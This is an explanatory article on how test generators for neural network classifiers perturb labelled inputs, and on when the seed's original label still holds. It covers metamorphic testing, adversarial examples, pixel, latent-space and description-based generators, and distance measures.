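# Testing neural networks with slightly altered inputs, and whether the original label still holds

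## Why testers alter labelled inputs, and what they assume

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might classify a scanned digit as a number from 0 to 9, a photograph as "cat" or "pizza", or a film review as "positive" or "negative". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To judge one, developers usually hold back some of their labelled examples as a test set, run the network on it and count how often the answer matches the label. This count is a fair guide to how the network will do on similar inputs. But inputs in actual use can differ from the test set in lighting, handwriting or wording, and the count does not show how well the network handles those differences.

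A test generator is a program that automatically creates new inputs, usually to make the model under test fail. Many generators start from a seed, which is an input with a known correct label, and apply a small change called a perturbation. They report a failure when the model's answer no longer matches the seed's label, so nobody has to label the new input. This works only if the perturbation hasn't changed the correct answer. Riccio and Tonella (2022) observed in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that existing generators assume it hasn't.

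### The oracle problem

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of that work settled how to check the outputs.

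The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have, so nobody has the right answer to test against. Reading digits is different because almost anyone can recognise a 5, but testers don't have enough people's time to label every new input. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the same problem for text, where new sentences are abundant but human labels are few and expensive. The paper's experiments included about 560,000 tests. At ten seconds per label, one person would need about 1,550 hours to label one new input for each test.

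The tester also cannot write a rule that gives the answer. A square-root function can reject negative numbers because its programmer knows exactly which inputs make sense. Nobody has a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels form a 5, which is much of the reason for training a network.

### Where the shortcut came from

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using passed tests and their answers to build new tests. Testers at the time set passed tests aside because they had revealed no error. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network and returns a distance of 34. That distance is hard to confirm in a large network, but the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the second distance is not also 34, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance. Similarly, swapping two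 equations in a system does not change its solution, so a program that solves such systems can be tested the same way.

Chen and colleagues noted that the route example does not hold in a network with one-way streets. The trip back may be longer there, and a tester who swapped the start and destination would then blame a correct program.

Adversarial examples gave the shortcut a second origin, with a different motive. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know how stable image classifiers are. For an image x and a wrong class l of their choosing, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network f answer l:

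minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

They could not solve this exactly for neural networks, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every sample they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known image network, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled every altered picture in one published set "ostrich".

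They count these answers as errors because, as they write early in the paper, a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later they wrote, more carefully, that imperceptibly tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class". The difference between "cannot" and "normally" hardly matters for changes that nobody can see, because a person who sees no change will give the same label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the phenomenon with two panda pictures that look identical. Test generators now also make changes that people can see. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) restate the assumption that minor alterations keep the label, and the tools they compare also brighten images, transform their geometry or synthesise new ones.

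The shortcut has very different support in its two origins. Testers can prove that a two-way route has the same length in both directions, but when they assume that a slightly altered 5 is still a 5, they are predicting what people will say when they look at it. That prediction can be wrong for one image and right for the next.

### The assumption written out

The notation comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The labelling oracle O maps every possible input either to one of the task's classes or to ⊥, which means "no label fits". For digits, O gives the answer people would give if they were shown the image and allowed to reject it. The model under test is f, x is a seed that f classifies correctly, and x′ is the altered input.

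The model makes a real error on x′ when it disagrees with the oracle about x′ itself:

f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

Checking this means asking people about x′, which is the expense the tester hoped to avoid. The tester therefore checks something else, for which the answer is already on file:

f(x′) ≠ O(x).

The two checks agree whenever O(x′) = O(x). To rely on the second one throughout, the tester fixes a perturbation limit ε, the largest change allowed under some measure of distance, and assumes label preservation:

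**for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, O(x′) = O(x).**

The distance might be the number of pixels that differ, or the largest change to any one pixel. The formula does not guarantee that the chosen distance matches how different the images look to people.

Many generators search for altered inputs on which the model's answer differs from the seed's label. If a perturbation has turned a 5 into a 6, a competent model will answer 6, and the search will count that as a success. The search therefore collects inputs whose correct label has changed along with the model's mistakes. This is why testers have to assume that the label survives in every altered input. If generators picked inputs at random, it would be enough for the label to survive in most of the inputs they actually produce.

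False alarms, meaning reported failures in which the model was right, make up a larger share of the reports for better models. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 images of a 5, and 20 of them become other digits. Two models both read those 20 correctly, but each reading is reported as a failure because the images are still labelled 5. The weaker model errs on 100 of the remaining 980 images and the stronger on 10. The weaker model therefore gets 120 reported failures, a sixth of them false alarms, while the stronger gets 30, two thirds of them false alarms. Riccio and Tonella cite a related result from their own earlier work, in which failure-inducing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the generator targeted a high-quality model than when it targeted a poor one.

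Label preservation is one case of a more general rule. A metamorphic relation links several inputs to what a correct program must do with them. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication, for two or more inputs:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In metamorphic testing, if the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. Rₒ can take different forms, as the sine function shows. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) uses the inputs x and π − x, whose sines must be equal. Mu et al. (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, use the relation f(x) = −f(−x), which sine also satisfies, so the outputs for x and −x must be opposite. The tester's shortcut is the case where Rᵢ is "x₂ lies within ε of x₁" and Rₒ is "the outputs are equal". Equality is common in the 191 relations for language tasks that Cho and colleagues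 collected, but some of the others require the answer to change or a sentiment to become stronger.

A metamorphic test does not strictly need a labelled seed. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pair of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, then repeated the question with a paraphrase. The model answered "neutral" the first time and "entailment" the second. At least one answer must be wrong, but a tester cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. In this case, the first was correct. If the seed is labelled and the model already classifies it correctly, the error must be in the answer to the altered input, provided that the label still holds.

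Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, treat any violation of a metamorphic relation as a sign of a fault. This is right by definition, because a metamorphic relation has to hold for every correct program, but it can be uncertain whether a given rule is such a relation. Their example replaces "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" and requires the sentiment label to stay the same. That is safe when the labels are positive, neutral and negative. If the task were to predict a rating from one to five stars, the same replacement could well change the correct answer. Whether such a rule holds depends on the task and its labels, so a tester has to check it again for each new task.

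### Validity, realism and label preservation

Discussions of generated inputs often confuse three distinct properties: validity, preservation of the seed's label, and realism. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign some label of the task, which need not be the seed's label. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, although the network will still return the name of an animal, because it accepts any image of the right size. An input is realistic if it looks like something that could occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally modified picture of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

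All of Riccio and Tonella's seed images of digits showed a 5, so the example here is a white handwritten 5 on a black background, altered in several ways.

- Add faint grey noise to the background. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, every background is black, so the image no longer looks like its neighbours. A person still reads a 5 at once. The image has lost some realism, but it is valid and has kept its label.
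- Brighten the whole image until it is almost white. One generator in their study did this to some seeds, and people could no longer recognise a digit. The image is invalid, so there is no label left to preserve.
- Draw a short stroke that joins the tail of the 5 to its stem. The result is a clean, ordinary 6. It is realistic and valid, and its label has changed.

The last image is dangerous because it looks normal. A filter that rejects strange images will pass it, and so will a person told only to throw out anything that is not a digit.

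Label preservation is a stronger condition than validity. An altered input that keeps its seed's label is valid because it has a label, but a valid input may have any label. Realism implies neither validity nor label preservation, and neither of them implies realism.

The meaning of "valid" varies, so anyone reading a generator's published results has to check what the word covers. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) use it to mean "plausible and human-recognizable" in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, which combines realism and recognisability. Mzoughi and colleagues score generators on naturalness, diversity, speed and the number of failures found, but not on label preservation, so a tool could do well on all four criteria while turning many of its 5s into 6s.

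Whether the original label can be reused also depends on the purpose of the test. Merabishvili and colleagues distinguish robustness testing, which applies changes that keep the meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for new valid inputs, often where the model's confidence in two classes is nearly equal. Reusing the label is a natural choice in robustness testing but much less reliable in generalisation testing, because an input that is ambiguous to the model may be ambiguous to people too.

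### Six possible outcomes

If the correct label of the altered input can differ from the seed's, "pass" and "fail" no longer reliably indicate whether the network was right. The table uses a 5 as the seed.

| Correct label of the altered input | Model's answer | What the test records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (kept) | 5 | Pass | The model was right |
| 5 (kept) | 3 | Failure | Real error |
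| 6 (changed) | 6 | Failure | False alarm: the model was right |
| 6 (changed) | 5 | Pass | Missed failure: the model was wrong |
| 6 (changed) | 8 | Failure | Real error, found by accident |
| No label fits | Any digit | Pass or failure | No verdict |

The two mistaken records are the classic errors of any fallible oracle. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by the software testing teacher Cem Kaner, describes them as the miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and the false alarm, where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Missed failures make the reused label unsound, and false alarms make it incomplete.

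A false alarm appears in the list of reported failures, and anyone who opens the image will see a 6. A missed failure is harder to notice because the test records it as a pass. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. In one of their examples, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but models trained to ignore small changes still answer 3, which counts as correct under the old label. A generator that keeps only the inputs on which the model's answer changed discards such cases and never reports them.

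In the fifth row, the test correctly reports that the model made an error, but the record lists the expected answer as 5 when it should be 6. This case requires at least three classes. In a two-class task, if the alteration changes the correct label, the model can give only the new label or the old one. The test reports a failure only when the model gives the new label, which is correct, so every reported failure on such an input is a false alarm.

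When no label fits an image, the model cannot be right, because it cannot answer "none of these", but the test still records a result. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to a set of digits that they described the images as hardly readable, and their network still gave the original label for 51% of them. A test that reuses labels would count those answers as passes and the other 49% as failures. For any image in the set that people cannot read, neither result is evidence of how well the model reads digits.

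## Ways to make a test input from a seed

Most test generators run the same loop and differ mainly in how they alter the input. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, wrote it out as an algorithm, which comes down to five steps:

1. Take a seed x with label y and run the model under test on it. If the model does not answer y, drop the seed.
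2. Make a set of slightly altered copies of x.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. If the model answers anything other than y for one of them, report that copy as a failure and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the most promising copies, alter those again and return to step 3. Give up when the budget runs out.

A copy is promising if the model is close to getting it wrong. Maryam and colleagues score each copy by taking the model's confidence in y and subtracting its highest confidence in any other class. Suppose the model is given an image of a 5, and its confidence is 0.90 for "5" and 0.06 for "6". The score is 0.84. A copy with confidences of 0.55 and 0.40 scores 0.15 and goes through to the next round. A score below zero counts as a failure. The score also falls when the image really is turning into a 6, and no step in the loop distinguishes this from a model error.

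This version alters copies at random and uses the scores to choose among them, so it needs only the model's outputs. A tester who can see inside the network can instead compute a gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the score. The tester can then choose alterations that move the score in the desired direction, so the search needs far fewer tries.

### Choosing the seeds

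Step 1 drops seeds that the model already misclassifies, because a wrong answer on the altered copy could not then be attributed to the alteration. The number of seeds left can vary a great deal. Maryam and colleagues gave each of their generators 100 seeds per task. With one generator, the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears, and the search turned all 14 into failures. With another, it recognised 87, and the search turned 86 into failures. The first generator had the higher failure rate, 100% against 98.85%, but produced only about a sixth as many failures.

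Seeds also differ in how close the model is to misclassifying them. A small change is enough for a seed with a score of 0.05, but the search may use its whole budget on a seed with a score of 0.99 without causing an error. In one of Merabishvili and colleagues' digit experiments, the search produced 15 images that people accepted as valid and the model got wrong. Twelve came from seeds that had failed the first confidence check and that the tool had adjusted until they passed. Discarding those seeds would have made the model look much more robust. Merabishvili and colleagues reused the same list of seeds when they compared settings of their generator, and anyone comparing two generators should do the same where the tools allow it.

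How often an altered input keeps its original label also depends on the seed's class. One short stroke can turn a 5 into a 6, so the rate measured on 5s may not hold for 0s.

### Changing the pixels

The oldest family of generators edits the image itself. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, wanted tests that would reach parts of a network that ordinary test images leave idle. Programmers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run, but for most of the networks in the study a single random input ran 100% of the code. Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons, the small computing units of the network. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t, and the neuron coverage of a set of inputs T is

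(number of neurons active for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of all neurons).

In the worked example, a photograph of a red car activates five of eight neurons, a coverage of 0.625. The random inputs that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore needs several models that do the same job. It starts from an image x that they all put in the same class c, picks one model j and one inactive neuron n at random, and changes the pixels to increase

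Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x).

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is model k's confidence in class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other models predicting c, the second lowers model j's confidence in c, and the third raises the idle neuron's output. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step DeepXplore computes the gradient of this sum, adjusts it to fit a constraint, changes the pixels slightly and checks whether the models now disagree.

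The constraints decide what kind of picture comes out:

- **Light.** Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount.
- **Occlusion.** Only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, though the rectangle can sit anywhere.
- **Blackout.** Several tiny squares may change, and only by getting darker, as if there were dirt on the lens.

Under the light constraint, a driving network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The road is in the same place in both pictures, so one expects the same correct answer. The case for keeping the original label is even stronger in the Android malware tests, where DeepXplore could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists such things as the permissions it requests. It could not delete entries or change the code, so a malicious app kept all its malicious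 functions.

DeepXplore depends less on label preservation than most of its successors. If two models give different answers to an image that has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, even if the alteration has turned a 5 into a 6. The seed does not need a label either. Its original label matters only when the tester wants to know *which* model is wrong. However, the tester has to find several comparable models, and the method misses any error they all share. The search found an average of one disagreement per second on a laptop.

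Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for other models by comparing one model's answers before and after the change. This puts the whole weight on label preservation. DLFuzz increases

Σ cᵢ − c + λ·Σ nᵢ,

where c is the model's confidence in its original answer, the cᵢ are its confidences in the next most likely classes (four by default), and the nᵢ are the outputs of ten neurons. The tool can choose neurons that past tests activated often, ones they activated rarely, ones with large weights, or ones near the threshold. All four strategies performed about equally well.

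DLFuzz also keeps a list of altered images to change further. An image joins the list if it raises neuron coverage and its distance from the original is less than 0.02. Guo, Jiang and colleagues expected changes this small to be invisible, and when they looked through all 366 reported failures, they found none that now showed something else. But the published procedure applies the limit only when adding images to the list, not when recording failures. For two of the digit models, the average distances were about 0.27 and 0.28. In the comparison with DeepXplore, which used only 20 random images for each model, DLFuzz took about 0.6 seconds per failure on digits and between 3 and 17 seconds on photographs. It was slowest on a network with 94,056 neurons, where choosing the neurons took much of the time.

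*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapts fuzzing, a method of testing ordinary software, to neural networks. A fuzzing tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. DeepHunter uses one of six measures of network coverage in place of code coverage. It takes a batch of images from a pool, favouring batches it has seldom used, and randomly transforms the images. It records any failures and puts the remaining images in a new batch, which joins the pool if it raises coverage.

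An image can go through this loop many times, so its changes add up. Xie and colleagues noted that very small changes rarely find failures, while large ones find many that are meaningless. DeepHunter can change an image's pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) or its geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). It can change pixel values repeatedly within a limit on pixel differences, but it allows at most one change of geometry in an image's whole history. After a rotation, the pixels no longer line up with the original, so DeepHunter measures later changes from the rotated copy, and the rotation itself doesn't count towards the limit. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, so whether a rotation preserves the label depends entirely on the range of angles the tester has allowed.

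DeepHunter was one of several such tools. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) credits TensorFuzz with bringing coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, and describes DeepSmartFuzzer, which uses a tree search to find the series of changes that raises coverage most. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on testing with coverage in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. The generators in those papers are based on the assumption that reaching more of a model's possible behaviour will uncover more of its errors, although Maryam and colleagues cite evidence that pursuing neuron coverage can produce invalid inputs.

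Whatever guides the search, tools in this family don't change the composition of the picture. They can dim, blur or tilt a photograph of a dog, but they cannot turn the dog's head. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) made this their main objection in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. If every test lies within a small pixel distance of a labelled image, the tests can reveal only faults in how the model reacts to small pixel changes. A handwritten 5 copied out by someone else keeps its label but lies far outside that distance.

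*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) makes a related objection to DeepHunter, that pixel limits control how alike two images look but do not guarantee that they show the same thing. Its tool alters images with CycleGAN, a pair of networks that can convert an image to another style and back, which leaves it slightly different from the original. A separate network, VGG-19, then computes high-level features for both images. CAGFuzz accepts the altered image if the similarity between the two sets of features exceeds 0.9, and returns it to the pool if it also raises coverage. The changes do not depend on the model under test, so a tester can try the same images on other models. However, the check that the label still holds depends on VGG-19, an image classifier that can itself have the blind spots the test is meant to find.

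### Changing an image inside a generative model

The test generators in this family use a generative model, which learns from many examples to produce new ones. Each image corresponds to a point in the model's latent space, a compact set of internal coordinates, and the test generator moves that point instead of editing pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but one of the models that Maryam and colleagues trained produces it from 100 numbers. A small step in latent space can change the slant of a digit or the pose of an animal, and the result should still look like something from the training data.

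Three kinds of model generate the images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an image into latent numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

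SINVAD (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) encodes a real test image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), takes steps in latent space and decodes the result. The seed's label comes from the dataset, and Maryam and colleagues expect the new image to keep that label because the search starts so close to a real image.

Dunn and colleagues used a GAN to generate seeds instead of starting from real images. They generated an image of a chosen class and used that class as the seed's label. This supplies as many seeds as the tester wants, but the seed's label is now also an assumption, because it is correct only if the image actually shows the chosen class.

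Their perturbation works inside the generator, which computes the image in a chain of 18 layers. At each of the first six, they add small numbers to the layer's output:

gᵢ′(o, p) = gᵢ(o) + p,

where o is what layer i receives and p is the addition. Early layers tend to control shape and position, while later ones deal more with edges and colours, so changing the early layers changes the content of the scene. The search starts with every addition at zero and follows the gradient until the model under test gives a chosen wrong answer by a set margin. The tester limits the total size of all the additions together.

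This limit does not always preserve the label. In earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues, people gave about 80% of the altered images the seed's label, which the researchers considered high enough for revealing faults. It probably is if someone looks at the failures afterwards, but someone who only counts them would be relying on a rule that fails for about one image in five.

The tool by Maryam and colleagues, which later papers call GIFTbench, runs the loop from the start of this section in the latent space of all three kinds of model. It keeps 25 latent points at a time. In each round it picks the ten best, cuts pairs of them at a random position, joins the first part of one to the second part of the other, and adds random noise. If a round brings no improvement, it doubles the noise. It also keeps each number in a point within the range that occurred during the model's training, because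 points outside that range tend to give unrealistic images.

The size of the first step makes a large difference. The VAE version found failures for 4 of 99 usable digit seeds with a small step, and for all 99 with a step ten times larger.

GIFTbench gives two of its three models the seed's class to help keep the image in that class. The GAN receives the class label each time it generates an image, and the diffusion model receives a text prompt that names the class. A setting called the guidance scale determines how closely the diffusion model follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for generating seeds and 1.4 for altering them. They write that a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt, so the prompt has less influence on the altered images, whose labels are most at risk.

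Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) describe Mimicry in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. The tool generates an image with StyleGAN, a GAN that offers fine control over its images, and finds the tested model's second choice of class. If the model classifies the image as "hen" and its second choice is "cock", Mimicry also generates a cock and searches for a mixture of the two latent points at which the model's classification changes. This quickly produces images on which the model is undecided, but it gives the weakest reason to trust the original label, because part of every mixture comes from the other class.

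Weissl and colleagues' own tool, HyNeA, steers a diffusion model towards a failure in four steps:

1. The diffusion model draws an image from random noise, for example of a pizza. HyNeA checks that the model under test recognises the pizza.
2. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model and freezes the original. The connections to the copy start at zero, so at first they change nothing.
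3. It scores the image on two counts: how far the model is from a chosen wrong answer, and how much the pixels differ from the first image.
4. It follows the gradient back through the model under test and all the steps of the diffusion process, adjusts the trainable copy and draws the image again. It stops when the model's answer changes.

Like earlier work by Dunn and colleagues (2021), HyNeA needs no photograph from a dataset. The argument for keeping the original label is that the pixels must stay close to those of the first image, while the diffusion model keeps the picture plausible.

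For photographs of objects, the label is the class that HyNeA specified. For faces, HyNeA specifies no class and uses the model's prediction on the first image as the reference, so any change in that prediction counts as a "misclassification". If HyNeA tries to change the prediction for "smiling" and puts a real smile on the face, the new prediction is correct, but the test still counts as a success.

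Weissl and colleagues measured what one test case costs. The ranges for objects cover three classifiers.

| Generator | Model runs, objects | Seconds, objects | Model runs, faces | Seconds, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 17–25 | 64–98 | 30 | 221 |
| Mimicry | 2,485–2,529 | 109–121 | 2,673 | 52 |
| GIFTbench | 282–700 | 190–213 | 1,796 | 1,217 |

HyNeA runs the model under test far less often, but each run involves tracing the gradient through the whole diffusion process, so the reduction in time is much smaller than the reduction in runs. It also needs access to the model's internals. GIFTbench and Mimicry can work from the model's outputs, so they suit testers who can reach a model only through someone else's service.

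Training or adapting the image generator takes additional time. Maryam and colleagues report 15 days to train their GAN on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 30 minutes to adapt a ready-made diffusion model to a single class. The diffusion model then took almost two seconds per image, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN. With the diffusion model, a search that uses all its 250 rounds of 25 images would take more than three hours for one seed if it generated them one at a time.

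### Keeping the latent change under control

Two methods from 2026 try to make movements in latent space less haphazard. Merabishvili and colleagues studied truncation, which pulls a latent point w towards the average point w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 the point moves halfway to the average. Images nearer the average look more realistic and vary less. One of the two searches, "first-flip", only lowers ψ until the model's answer changes. In one published example, the model correctly classified an image that people had rejected as a digit, then misclassified it after lowering ψ had turned it into a valid one.

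The other search mixes in some of the latent features of a rival class, as Mimicry does, and looks for the smallest share of the rival that changes the network's answer. The hope is that the original label still holds when that share is small. Without truncation, this search needed 504 digit seeds to produce 25 such images. It needed only 161 when the tool lowered ψ separately for each seed until the seed became usable. On small colour photographs, lowering ψ in this way barely helped (255 seeds instead of 275), while a fixed ψ of 0.5 reduced the number to 118, so a tester would have to find the right setting for each dataset.

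*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that changes one feature at a time and decides for each feature whether the original label still holds. StyleGAN has thousands of internal channels, many of which control a recognisable feature, such as eyebrow height or lighting. In the main example, the model under test classifies whether a person is wearing glasses.

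Detect first uses gradients to find the channels to which the model is most sensitive. This takes about six seconds, compared with 140 for trying all 9,088 channels one by one. It then changes each of these channels by a fixed amount and keeps those that cut the model's score for its answer by more than 40%. For each channel kept, a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about pictures, uses the original, the altered image and a map of the differences to answer whether the change affects the glasses. Detect repeats this over several images and takes the majority answer as the result for the channel.

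If the channel is unrelated to glasses, Detect keeps the seed's label and counts the tested model's reaction as a fault. If the channel is related to glasses, Detect searches for the point at which the tested model's prediction changes and queries the vision-language model for a new label. Most other generators in this section reuse the seed's label in both cases.

This revealed a difference between two networks that both recognised glasses with more than 99% accuracy. Irrelevant features, such as eyebrow height or clothing, accounted for 86 of 415 strong reactions in the first network and 113 of 168 in the second.

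Chen, Weissl and Stocco define a feature as irrelevant only if changing it never alters the correct label, which a vote over a few examples cannot establish. A single channel may also change more than one feature, for example by shifting the glasses as well as raising the eyebrows. When a change clearly affects the glasses, Detect treats the feature as relevant even if something else has moved too. This is the cautious choice because the image then gets a new label. For tasks that need an expert, such as telling dog breeds apart, Chen, Weissl and Stocco don't use the vision-language model, so Detect no longer protects the label. With or without that model, Detect takes about 1 to 4 seconds per test, compared with 12 to 97 for Mimicry.

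### Changing a description of the input

The third family of methods alters an explicit, human-readable description of the input. DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) represents a handwritten digit as a vector drawing in which a few control points determine the curves. The tool moves a control point slightly, redraws the digit and converts it back into pixels for the classifier. It searches for the frontier of the model's behaviour, where a small movement changes the classifier's answer.

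Everything that the description leaves out stays fixed. Moving a control point cannot add grey noise to the background or wash out the whole image, so the result is nearly always clean strokes on black. The strokes can form a shape that nobody has written before, which pixel noise would hardly ever produce. Moving one point slightly leaves most of the digit unchanged, which is the argument for keeping the label. But the format guarantees only that the image is made of strokes, so the tail of a 5 can still close up and turn it into a 6.

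The main drawback of these methods is that someone has to design a description for each kind of input. Merabishvili and colleagues point out that the methods depend on how faithfully the description represents the input. A few curves are enough for a digit, but nobody has a comparable list of control points for a photograph of a dog. A large part of the appeal of latent spaces is that a network learns them by itself. Chen, Weissl and Stocco cite results in which Mimicry did better than SINVAD and DeepJanus at finding images near the point where a model's answer changes.

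Maryam and colleagues count a simulator's parameters as the same kind of description. The simulator that draws a road for a driving model also stores where the lane runs. If the tester bends the road, the simulator can calculate the correct steering for the new bend, so the tester does not have to reuse the old answer, an advantage that digits do not offer.

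## How large a change can be before the label changes

When no simulator can calculate a new label, the tester has to keep the change small enough for the original label to hold. How often it holds depends on the limit ε and on the distance measure ε applies to.

### Three measures of distance

To a program, a grey digit is a list of numbers, one per pixel, here on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Subtracting the seed from the altered image gives a list of changes, Δ. Testers usually measure its size in one of three ways:

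- **L0** counts the pixels that changed, whether by a little or a lot.
- **L2** is straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- **L∞** is the largest change to any single pixel.

If three pixels change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.4.

A limit on one measure of change can still allow a large change on another. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.3 lets all 28 × 28 = 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by 0.3 at once, which is an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The same limit rules out turning a single pixel from black to white, although that is an L2 distance of only 1. Readers therefore need to know the measure and the pixel scale to interpret a published limit, ε. On the 0–255 scale that image files use, 0.3 becomes 76.5.

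None of the three measures accounts for where the changed pixels are. Suppose the seed is a 3 in pure black and white, 20 rows tall. The table compares three changes to it. The last changes as many pixels as the example by Tramèr and colleagues in which a 3 became a 5.

| Change to the 3 | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the whole digit one pixel sideways | At least 40 | At least 6.3 | 1 | A 3 |
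| Fade the strokes to 0.7 and raise the background to 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 | A 3 with less contrast |
| Reverse 20 well-chosen pixels | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | A 5 |

The sideways move changes at least two pixels in every row, one where a stroke begins and one where it ends. Under both L0 and L2, the 5 is closer to the seed than either of the pictures that still show a 3. An L∞ limit of 0.3 excludes the 5, but it also excludes the harmless sideways move.

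### The smallest change that gives another label

Tramèr and colleagues define a quantity that a tester would very much like to know. For a seed x with label y, it is the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different correct class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

A single image is enough to set an upper bound on ε*(x). The 5 in the table shows that ε* is at most 20 for that 3, measured in L0. Showing that ε* is at least 15 would require collecting people's answers for every image that differs from the 3 in fewer than 15 pixels, and there are far too many of those.

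A limit below ε*(x) ensures that the seed cannot turn into another digit, but the seed can still become unreadable, because the definition of ε*(x) leaves out ⊥. With an L∞ limit of 0.5 or more, any image can become a uniform grey rectangle, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from middle grey, so such a limit cannot guarantee the label of any seed.

Most test generators apply one ε to all their seeds, although ε* differs from seed to seed. Suppose a set contains a 4 with a nearly closed top, which becomes a 9 at an L∞ distance of 0.25, and a broad round 0, which becomes another digit only at 0.45. A common limit of 0.35 is too large for the 4, because some of the images it allows are 9s. It is also too small for the 0, because it excludes changes between 0.35 and 0.45 that could not turn it into another digit. A limit that is safe for every seed has to stay below the smallest ε* in the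 set, which here is the 4's 0.25.

Giving each seed its own limit solves only part of this problem, because a distance limit allows the same amount of change in every direction, while people tolerate far more change in some directions than in others. Under L0, any limit large enough to allow the sideways move of the 3 also allows the 5. A tester who sets the limit below 20 to exclude the 5 also excludes the sideways move, and so cannot test how the model handles digits that are slightly off centre.

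### Why no distance fits people's labels perfectly

Tramèr and colleagues call this problem distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is *aligned* with the labelling oracle if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

If this fails for even one set of three images, the distance is misaligned. The example of the 3 shows that L0 and L2 are both misaligned. Photographs give clearer examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. They then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph, and the goldfinch was still clearly visible.

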